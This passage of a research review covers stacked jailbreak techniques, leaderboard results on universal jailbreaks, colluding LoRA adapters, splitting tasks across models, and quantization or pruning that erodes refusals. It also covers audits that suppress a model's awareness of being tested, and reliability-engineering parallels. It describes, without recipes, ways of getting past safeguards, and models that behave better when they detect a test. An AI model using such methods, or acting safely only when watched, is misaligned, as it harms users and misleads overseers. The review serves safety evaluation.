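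The tax is one reason stacking can fail. An attack that disguises a request thoroughly may get past a refusal but leave the model unable to give a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But the loss was much smaller for stronger models. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could also decode some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not.

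This is some evidence that Bugnot and colleagues would find more synergy on newer models, at least among pairs that failed because the model couldn't follow the prompt. The evidence is only indirect because the science questions were harmless and Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of ability separately from whether a model would refuse.

They also tested whether each jailbreak could get past the classifier that Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges, using 25 harmful biology requests on three models. The most successful jailbreak had only one mechanism, a string of text that an automated search had tuned against the classifier. It got past the classifier in 92 to 100% of cases and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. The next most successful combined two mechanisms and got past the classifier in 84% of cases on two of the models, while reducing their performance by 10 to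 14%. Most of the others had success rates near zero. So one well-optimised technique can work better than several ordinary ones combined, and the number of mechanisms is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

The catalogue can't show whether stacking helps, because Zhu and colleagues did not test the mechanisms in each stacked jailbreak separately. The stacked jailbreaks were also more likely to come from Anthropic's bug bounty programme or from red-teaming organisations (14 of 17, compared with 6 of the 11 jailbreaks with one mechanism). Red-teamers who attack deployed safeguards may write better jailbreaks, however many mechanisms they use.

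### The AI Security Leaderboard

The largest test of combined jailbreak techniques on recent models is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The researchers split publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, called primitives. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work alone. The others add context, transform the text or follow up on the model's first answer. A composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with every detail filled in. The primitives allow more than 100 million valid variants.

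Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen variants and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. They allowed at most one text or media transformation in each, because chains of transformations tend to produce prompts that models can't parse. Bugnot and colleagues had a similar problem, with rewrites that erased each other. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

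| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Without any jailbreak, all four models refused nearly every request, even when Timm and colleagues repeated it ten times, so the variants caused the failures on Grok and Gemini. The experiment can't separate the effect of combining techniques from the effect of including one strong technique, because it had no group of single-technique variants. Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks often become more effective in combination, and recommend that developers test combinations for this reason. The recommendation is sensible, but these results don't show how often a combination works better than the techniques it contains.

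The expert variants may have outperformed the random ones by adding together techniques that each help a little, without any synergy between them. For each primitive, Timm and colleagues calculated a marginal lift, which is the success rate of the random variants that include it minus the rate of those that don't. The five primitives that the expert favoured most all had positive lifts, and five that the expert left out had lifts near zero or below. The 75% threshold would then exaggerate the difference between the random and expert variants. If many random variants succeed on 60 to 70% of requests, raising each by 20 percentage points pushes all of them over the threshold.

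The threshold also makes the counts conservative. On a human-labelled sample, the automated evaluators missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the evaluators missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The miss rate can't be uniform, since ten expert variants did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the table would still leave out any variant that works on half of all requests, though such a variant is plainly dangerous.

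FAR.AI uses the same toolkit to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in which it asks developers to make their models resist these primitives and their combinations. The standard covers only fixed attacks, not those that adjust to a model's answers, such as the automated search that did best against Anthropic's classifier. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It estimates that an attacker with its toolkit would spend under $300 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For either of the other two models, it estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

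### How common and how transferable is synergy?

Bugnot and colleagues provide the only direct estimate, 5 to 14%, for pairs of mostly weak techniques on three old models. Their criterion is also lenient, since a pair that meets it may still be much weaker than the best single technique. The share of pairs that would exceed an additive prediction is probably smaller. No comparable figure exists for current models, because neither Zhu and colleagues nor Timm and colleagues compared combinations with their component techniques.

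On some current models, combining jailbreak techniques adds little because simpler attacks already work. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of cases, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Testing combinations is more useful on models that resist most single techniques but not every combination of them.

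No pair succeeded on all three models, but this is weak evidence against transfer. If one pair in ten succeeded on each model, and success on one model were unrelated to success on another, about one of the 132 pairs would succeed on any given two models, and the chance that even one succeeded on all three would be about 12%. Bugnot and colleagues mention three pairs that succeeded on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo, so there may be a little transfer between the two weaker models.

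Single primitives may transfer more easily. Timm and colleagues report three that raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and three whose effects varied. But no variant was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Results can also change between versions of one model. All ten expert variants that were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 failed to reach the threshold on Grok 4.5, while the number of universal jailbreaks in the other domains stayed similar or rose. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that a pair found dangerous or harmless in one version will be so in the next.

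Rarity also makes averages misleading. Suppose 131 pairs each succeed on 1% of requests and one pair succeeds on 90%. The average is 1.7%, which hides the only pair an attacker needs. A tester who tries 20 of the pairs at random has an 85% chance of missing it. Testing all 132 pairs avoids this, but 100 million variants would require some kind of automated search.

Published rates for the newest models have the same ambiguity. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt on requests about chemical weapons. That average could mean that every attack works 1.4% of the time, or that one attack in seventy always works and the rest never do. An attacker would have to keep trying in the first case, but would have a reliable method in the second once they found it. *SoK*, a survey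 of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), makes the related criticism that attack success rates can hide whether an attack works consistently across runs and whether it transfers between models.

Ranking techniques by marginal lift can also miss a strong pair. Suppose technique A adds 54 points when technique B is present and subtracts 6 points when it isn't. If B is in one-tenth of the variants, A's average effect is 0.1 × 54 − 0.9 × 6 = 0, so a tester who ranks techniques by lift will discard A.

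Reporting the highest rate next to the average would reveal such pairs, but the highest of many rates is partly due to luck, so the top pairs need a second test on new requests. Timm and colleagues partly did this. They screened each variant on 8 requests per domain, tested those that passed on 24 different ones, and only then ran the full set of 72. The full set included the 32 requests already used for selection, so its scores may still be slightly too high. Scoring only the other 40 would avoid this.

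## Does a model that passes alone stay safe when it is modified or joined to other parts?

A model that passes alone does not always stay safe when it is modified or joined to other parts. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) describes an AI system as a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or sending an email, plus rules about which capabilities make others possible. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden one. Spera gives a short proof that joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

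The smallest example of two agents that are safe alone but unsafe together has three capabilities and one rule. Suppose one office agent can read customer records, another can send email outside the company, and leaking the records is forbidden. The only rule is that reading and sending together make leaking possible. To find what a system can reach, Spera starts with its capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. For either agent alone, this stops at once because the agent lacks one of the two capabilities the rule requires. Together the agents have both, so the rule applies and they can leak the records.

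Engineers often draw such systems as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. In the office example, leaking requires both reading and sending, so an arrow to leaking from either one alone would be false, but without such an arrow the graph shows no way to leak. Every route through such a graph starts from a single capability, so if a route leads to something forbidden, the agent that held the starting capability was already unsafe alone. The graph therefore always shows two safe agents as safe together. An engineer can add an artificial node that stands for "reading and sending", but only after noticing that the pair matters. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities. Pairwise testing does not share the graph's weakness, since a tester who ran the two agents together could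 find the leak.

Spera acknowledges that logicians already knew the underlying mathematics and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The theorem shows only that unsafe combinations exist. Spera's nearest evidence on frequency is that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These are ordinary dependencies, like needing both a flight search and a hotel search before pricing a holiday. They show that the structure behind the counterexample is common, but not how often it leads to harm.

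The framework also can't represent protections, because it assumes that adding a capability never takes another away. Under that assumption, every part of a safe set is safe, but a chatbot can be safe with a filter and unsafe without it. Using the framework also requires someone to write down the rules by which capabilities combine. An engineer may be able to do that for file access and email, but nobody can list the rules by which millions of weights combine, so for models the evidence has to come from experiments.

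### Parts that fail only together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) demonstrates the problem inside a single model. An adapter is a small module of extra weights that gives a model a new skill, and users can download several from public repositories and merge them into one model. Ding built a pair of adapters, one for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics, each with fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. Ding then tested models on plain AdvBench requests, with no jailbreak technique. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the attack success rate was 0.0% with either adapter alone. With both, it was 100% according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the rate with both was 98.2%.

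Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the problem. The models refused between 0.4% and 3.0% of harmless requests in every configuration, and their general ability hardly changed. Ding also tried a tool that inspects an adapter's weights for signs of damage to safety, but the tool did not clearly distinguish the colluding adapters from a harmless one.

Ding tested whether merging adapters is harmful in general by combining each of the two with an ordinary coding adapter. Neither mixture suppressed refusals in the same way, so the failure depends on this particular pair, and almost all of it comes from the interaction between the two adapters.

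Ding designed the adapters to fail together, so the experiment shows that an attacker can defeat a repository that checks uploads one at a time, but it gives little evidence about adapters that people make in good faith. Failure rates were also highest on the benchmark that supplied the training requests, and lower on HarmBench. Ding found high joint failure rates with sets of three and four adapters too. Checking every pair might not expose such a set, but the experiment did not test this because it compared the whole set only with its individual adapters.

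Models can also be combined without merging any weights. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split a malicious task into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. A capable model that refuses malicious requests handled the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse handled the easy but malicious ones. A person divided the task in some experiments, and the weaker model did in others. The combinations produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

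The capable model is safe alone because it is unwilling to do the whole task, and the other model because it is unable to. This matches Spera's counterexample, with skill and willingness as the two capabilities the forbidden step requires. This combination is harder to prevent than a bad pair of adapters, because the capable model receives only harmless requests. It would still help even if its developer trained it to refuse every malicious request.

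### Quantization, pruning and further training

Quantization can also change a model after its safety tests, without anyone adding a part. It stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

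Quantization alone causes this effect, so a tester could find it by running a safety test on the quantized model, without adding a second perturbation. But results for one model don't reliably predict results for another. The method that cut refusals by 68 points on Llama 3.2 1B cut them by only 12 on Mistral 7B, and a milder format changed refusals by less than 3 points on every model Kadadekar tried it with.

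In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring an interaction. They changed the sampling settings of two models, then made the same change to 4-bit versions of them. They report attack success rates for three of the four combinations of model version (original or 4-bit) and sampling settings (original or changed).

| Model | Neither change | New sampling only | 4-bit only | Both | 4-bit rate that would mean no additive interaction |
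| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 29.8% | not tested | 42.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.2% | 9.4% | not tested | 17.9% | 17.7% |

If quantization alone left Llama at 0.3%, the two changes have a synergy of 12.6 points. If quantization alone raised the rate to 12.9%, their effects add. At any higher rate, one change masks part of the other's effect. Two other 4-bit methods in the same study used harmless example data and produced rates of 16.9% and 18.5% in Llama without the new sampling settings. If the method in the table behaves like them, there is no synergy.

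The examples used during quantization matter too. With one 4-bit method, Llama's rate was 18.5% when Chen and colleagues supplied ten harmless examples and 77.4% when they supplied ten harmful ones. The increase may come from combining harmful examples with quantization, or from the harmful examples alone, since they can also damage a model that isn't quantized. To find out which, a tester would have to train the full-precision model on the same ten harmful examples.

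Quantization can also mask a failure. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) describes tampering with the stored weights of two small models until both answered most harmful requests, then quantizing the tampered models. Converting Llama-3.2-3B to 8 bits barely changed its attack success rate, but converting it to 4 bits cut the rate from 84.9% to 39.6%. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the rate fell from 86.8% to 62.3%. Unless the untampered Llama model already answered at least 45% of the requests, quantization could not have lowered its rate by as many points, so the Llama result must be masking on the additive scale. An auditor who tests only the 4-bit copy would therefore underestimate the danger of the unquantized file.

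Pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, can also make a model unsafe. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until a user prunes it, after which up to 95.7% of jailbreak tests succeed. Like the colluding adapters, this model was built to become unsafe, so the result doesn't show what pruning does to a model that nobody has tampered with.

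Further training can hide a model's safety mechanisms. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of safety prompt on two small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. This table gives the results for the kind that reduced harmful answers the most.

| Model | Safety prompt | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | School maths correct |
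| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B | no | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| R1-8B | yes | 17% | 1% | 77% |
| R1-7B | no | 45% | 29% | 92% |
| R1-7B | yes | 23% | 1% | 81% |

Li and colleagues took the loss of mathematical ability as a sign that reasoning and refusal might compete inside the model. When they removed neurons that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples, the model gave clearly fewer harmful answers on both benchmarks. Removing a random 20% of neurons had no such effect. They concluded that the reasoning training had masked the safety mechanisms without removing them.

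The prompts alone are weak evidence for this, because a model that follows instructions may refuse only because the prompt tells it to. The neuron experiment is better evidence, but a model with damaged reasoning may be less able to write a harmful answer, whether or not it refuses more often. The safety examples also came from AdvBench, one of the two test benchmarks, and the random removal did not spare the neurons those examples used. A better control would remove neurons for an unrelated skill while sparing the same safety neurons. There is also some doubt about what the training masked, since Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not start from safety-aligned models.

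A masked protection can still be useful to a developer, because reactivating it may take less work than training it again. Li and colleagues reactivated masked protection by adjusting a small set of added weights. An auditor should still record the model as failing, since users get the version in which the protection doesn't work. The auditor should also repeat the test after any later training, which could mask the protection again.

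### Tests that suppress a model's awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in an audit because it has recognised the audit, and could still fail in ordinary use. Some developers test for this by finding activation patterns that distinguish tests from real conversations, suppressing them, and rerunning the same scenarios. The rerun combines two perturbations: the suppressed activations and the scenario's unusual prompt or context.

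Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes experiments of this kind, both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer automated audits. According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, suppression made the model mention testing less often and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

Later models showed a narrower effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts but had little effect on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved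 less often than Opus 4.6 did without it. Anthropic also reported signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being tested and reasoned about grading, but judged that these had only modest effects on its behaviour.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, found that suppressing test awareness in two models made neither more likely to favour its own survival. This is some evidence that test awareness had not lowered their self-preservation scores. The study lacked such evidence for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had a low score of 12.7% and mentioned being evaluated in 42.6% of its responses. Its score could mean that it lacks the bias or that it behaved well because it recognised the test.

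A null result is hard to interpret if the suppression was incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that its method reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on awareness it did not put into words. A positive result can also mislead, because disturbing a model's activations may make it more compliant for reasons unrelated to testing. An auditor can check this by suppressing an unrelated pattern with the same strength. If cooperation with misuse rises just as much, the increase is not evidence that awareness of testing affected the model's behaviour.

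Anthropic also suggested that considering whether a situation is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. In that case, suppression disables a protection that would also work in real use, and the audit without suppression is more accurate. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be very hard to test. One way would be to apply the same suppression to harmful requests from real users. If the model cooperates more with those requests too, considering whether a situation is a test probably also protects against misuse in real use.

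Some audits have already run into this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The summary of the Mythos Preview card recommends relying more on the roughly 71% of audit scenarios with no internal sign of awareness. But the scenarios a model recognises as tests may also be the most extreme, so leaving them out could make the model look safer simply because the remaining scenarios are milder.

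### What to test when the combinations are too many

A repository with 1,000 adapters contains 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests to each combination and can process 1,000 answers a second, testing the single adapters takes under two minutes, the pairs about 14 hours, and the triples 192 days. For a repository of 10,000 adapters, the size Ding uses as an example, testing the triples would take more than 500 years.

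A covering array doesn't help much here. Fourteen tests are enough to cover every pair of 1,000 adapters, but each test would load about 500 adapters at once. Nobody deploys a model like that, and masking would probably hide most of the failures.

Testing only the combinations that people use takes far less time. If users of the repository load 5,000 different combinations, the same tester can check all of them in under nine minutes, then check each new one when somebody first requests it. The test should cover the complete assembly, with the adapters merged, the weights in their final number format, and the system prompt and filters in place. Results for the original model do not carry over, because compression can weaken, preserve or improve a model's security while its task scores stay almost the same (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*).

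Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share the same weights but have different safeguards, and it identifies which one each section evaluates. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled such requests better on Anthropic's own chat website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A company that uses the model with its own system prompt can't assume the same improvement.

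The original developer often can't run the final test, because somebody else makes the last change. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that when further training weakens a model's refusals, the damage is in the retrained copy, not in the released model. They argue that whoever did the training is usually best placed to measure that damage. Their software library runs the same seven safety benchmarks on any version of a model, so a company can compare its copy with the original.

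Simpler screening can help decide which versions to test first. Kadadekar measured how much the opening words and length of a model's refusals changed after quantization. This screen flagged all ten versions that had lost refusals with little or no loss of quality (the nine above and one borderline case) and left 23 of 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on these 45 versions, so it may do worse on others. Simple measurements of the models' internals did not reliably identify the dangerous versions.

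An engineer can write down the rules for tools and permissions, so Spera's method can check a whole assembly of them quickly, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera also proposes listing in advance every minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A new group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain a set on the list.

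An engineer can test whether a given set is minimal in this sense by running the reachability check once on the full set and once with each member left out. This takes little time, so the paper's claim that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make it very hard for large systems, appears to be mistaken. The difficulty is that the list of minimal unsafe sets can be extremely long. If a forbidden task has ten steps and either of two tools can perform each step, the list has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries.

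Testing the exact assembly works only when a company or repository knows what it is. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adversary builds the assembly from separate models, and no single developer sees the whole. They recommend extending red-teaming beyond single models. A developer could, for example, give a red team both the new model and a weaker one without safeguards, and measure how much more harm the team can do with both than with the weaker one alone.

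## How does reliability engineering treat failures that strike several protections at once?

Reliability engineers list the smallest combinations of failures that can make a system fail, then estimate how often one cause produces several of those failures together. This estimate matters most for a system with several protections, because one cause can defeat all of them. Multiplying the protections' separate failure rates ignores shared causes and can greatly underestimate how often all the protections fail together.

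### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, back to the failures that could cause it. H.A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of a course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

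The branches of the tree meet at gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. A cut set is any group of failures that together cause the unwanted event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the event.

*Cut Sets* (2025) gives the example of a cooling loop that fails when the pump on one pipeline and the valve on the other both fail. Suppose the loop has two pipelines, each with one pump and one valve, and either pipeline can do the cooling alone. The loop then fails if (pump 1 or valve 1) and (pump 2 or valve 2) fail. Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal cut sets, each with one part from each pipeline.

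If both pipelines also need the same power supply, the loop fails when (pump 1 or valve 1 or power) and (pump 2 or valve 2 or power) fail. Multiplying this out gives nine combinations, five of which include the power supply. Losing power is enough by itself to make the loop fail, so an engineer can discard the larger combinations that contain it. That leaves the original four pairs and one cut set whose only member is the power supply.

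If each pump and valve fails with probability 0.01, each pair fails with probability 0.0001, and the four pairs together contribute about 0.0004 to the probability of losing cooling. A power supply that fails with probability 0.001 raises the total to about 0.0014. The supply is a tenth as likely to fail as any one pump or valve, yet it causes about 70% of the losses of cooling.

The number of failures in a minimal cut set is the interaction order of that way of failing. Spera's minimal unsafe sets have the same structure, with capabilities in place of failures. But a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates can't represent masking, because an extra failure in such a tree never makes the system work again.

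Multiplying the individual failure probabilities in a cut set assumes that the failures are independent. The probability that A and B both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. An engineer can use B's ordinary failure probability for the second number only if A's failure doesn't make B's more or less likely. A fault tree can account for a shared cause if somebody has drawn it in. An engineer who forgot the power supply would calculate 0.0004 and see no sign that anything was missing.

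### The beta factor

In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. Engineers can't draw every shared cause separately, so they often add one event to the fault tree to stand for all of them.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to estimate the probability that a shared cause makes several protections fail at once. A channel is one of several components that can do the same job, and beta is the fraction of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose two channels each fail with probability 0.01. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If beta is 0.1, a shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each channel also fails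 for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so both fail separately with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or about 11 times the probability under independence.

Adding a third channel barely helps. The joint failure probability falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas it would be one in a million if the channels failed independently. Even a beta of 0.01 nearly doubles the two-channel probability, from 0.0001 under independence to 0.0002. In a safeguard stack, a channel fails when it misses a harmful request, so the same calculation gives the probability that all channels miss it.

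The model is crude because it assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. A real cause might disable only two channels out of four. More elaborate models use several parameters but need more data. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which measures correlated misses among AI safeguards, Yang (2026) notes that beta also doesn't show how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

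### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Power supplies and floods are obvious shared causes of failure, but programs can also fail together when separate teams wrote them without talking to each other. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that such programs will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

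Eckhardt and Lee imagine everybody who might write the program. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of these people whose programs would fail on it. A program chosen at random therefore fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*). Two programs chosen separately both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of one program, and the average of θ² is the joint failure rate of two. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so:

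joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the independent prediction. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose each version fails half the time on the same hard tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

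Adding more versions only slowly reduces the rate at which all of them fail together, to 1.25% with three and 0.31% with five. If some inputs would make any version fail, that rate can never drop below the share of those inputs. Under majority voting, adding versions can even make the result worse, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input that 60% of programmers would get wrong.

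Even small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the target is very high reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case where only about 1% of inputs caused any failures and no input made more than 10% of programs fail. A majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but seventeen given the differences in difficulty.

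The result is an average over randomly chosen programs, and a particular pair may fail together less often. It also depends on everyone being drawn from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, asked what happens if the two programs come from deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, so the squared difficulty becomes a product:

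joint failure rate = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. The table uses the example above, with each method failing half the time on the tenth of inputs that is hard for it.

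| Overlap between the two hard tenths | Inputs hard for both | Joint failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 10% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5% | 1.25% |
| What chance would produce | 1% | 0.25% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Littlewood and Miller also showed that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A × θ_B can't exceed the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair can still be worse than an all-A pair if method B is much less reliable. The benefit comes from using methods that tend to fail on different inputs, and even methods that look quite different can tend to fail on the same ones.

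### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

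The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

Dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. Knight and Leveson published joint failures for every pair with one program from each university, and these four pairs show the range. The predictions come from multiplying the two programs' individual failure rates.

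| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |

Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently, but program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on, so adding it as a second check would have caught none of program 8's failures. A single beta for all 27 programs would hide this difference, so anyone who relies on a particular pair of protections needs to measure that pair.

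About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification didn't cause this mistake, and using a different programming language wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

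Their result came from one problem and from programs of at most about a thousand lines, so they did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment lacked the disciplined process that N-version programming requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis as calling their process a "casual programming process". The critics pointed to a UCLA project in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

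Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, as some had in their own experiment. The UCLA researchers hadn't tested whether failures were independent. Their specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

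Knight and Leveson also disagreed with one critic about what counts as failure. The critic argued that the system produces a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, because otherwise the computer can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Either view can be right, depending on whether the system can stop safely. For example, two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. An aircraft in flight may have no safe way to stop.

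The best evidence against the critics is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one used at UCLA. According to Knight and Leveson, its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the 1991 paper on the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with Eckhardt, Caglayan and others. The wider question was still open for some researchers in 2005, when Cai, Lyu and Vouk called reliability and fault correlation a "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

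Redundancy did help in the original experiment, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three with majority voting failed on about 40, compared with about one expected under independence.

These results matter again because language models have made code easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. Versions written by models with similar training data may well fail on the same inputs, as programs written by students 3,000 miles apart did.

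### Two healthy units switched off

Identical backups are an extreme case of protections that can fail together. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

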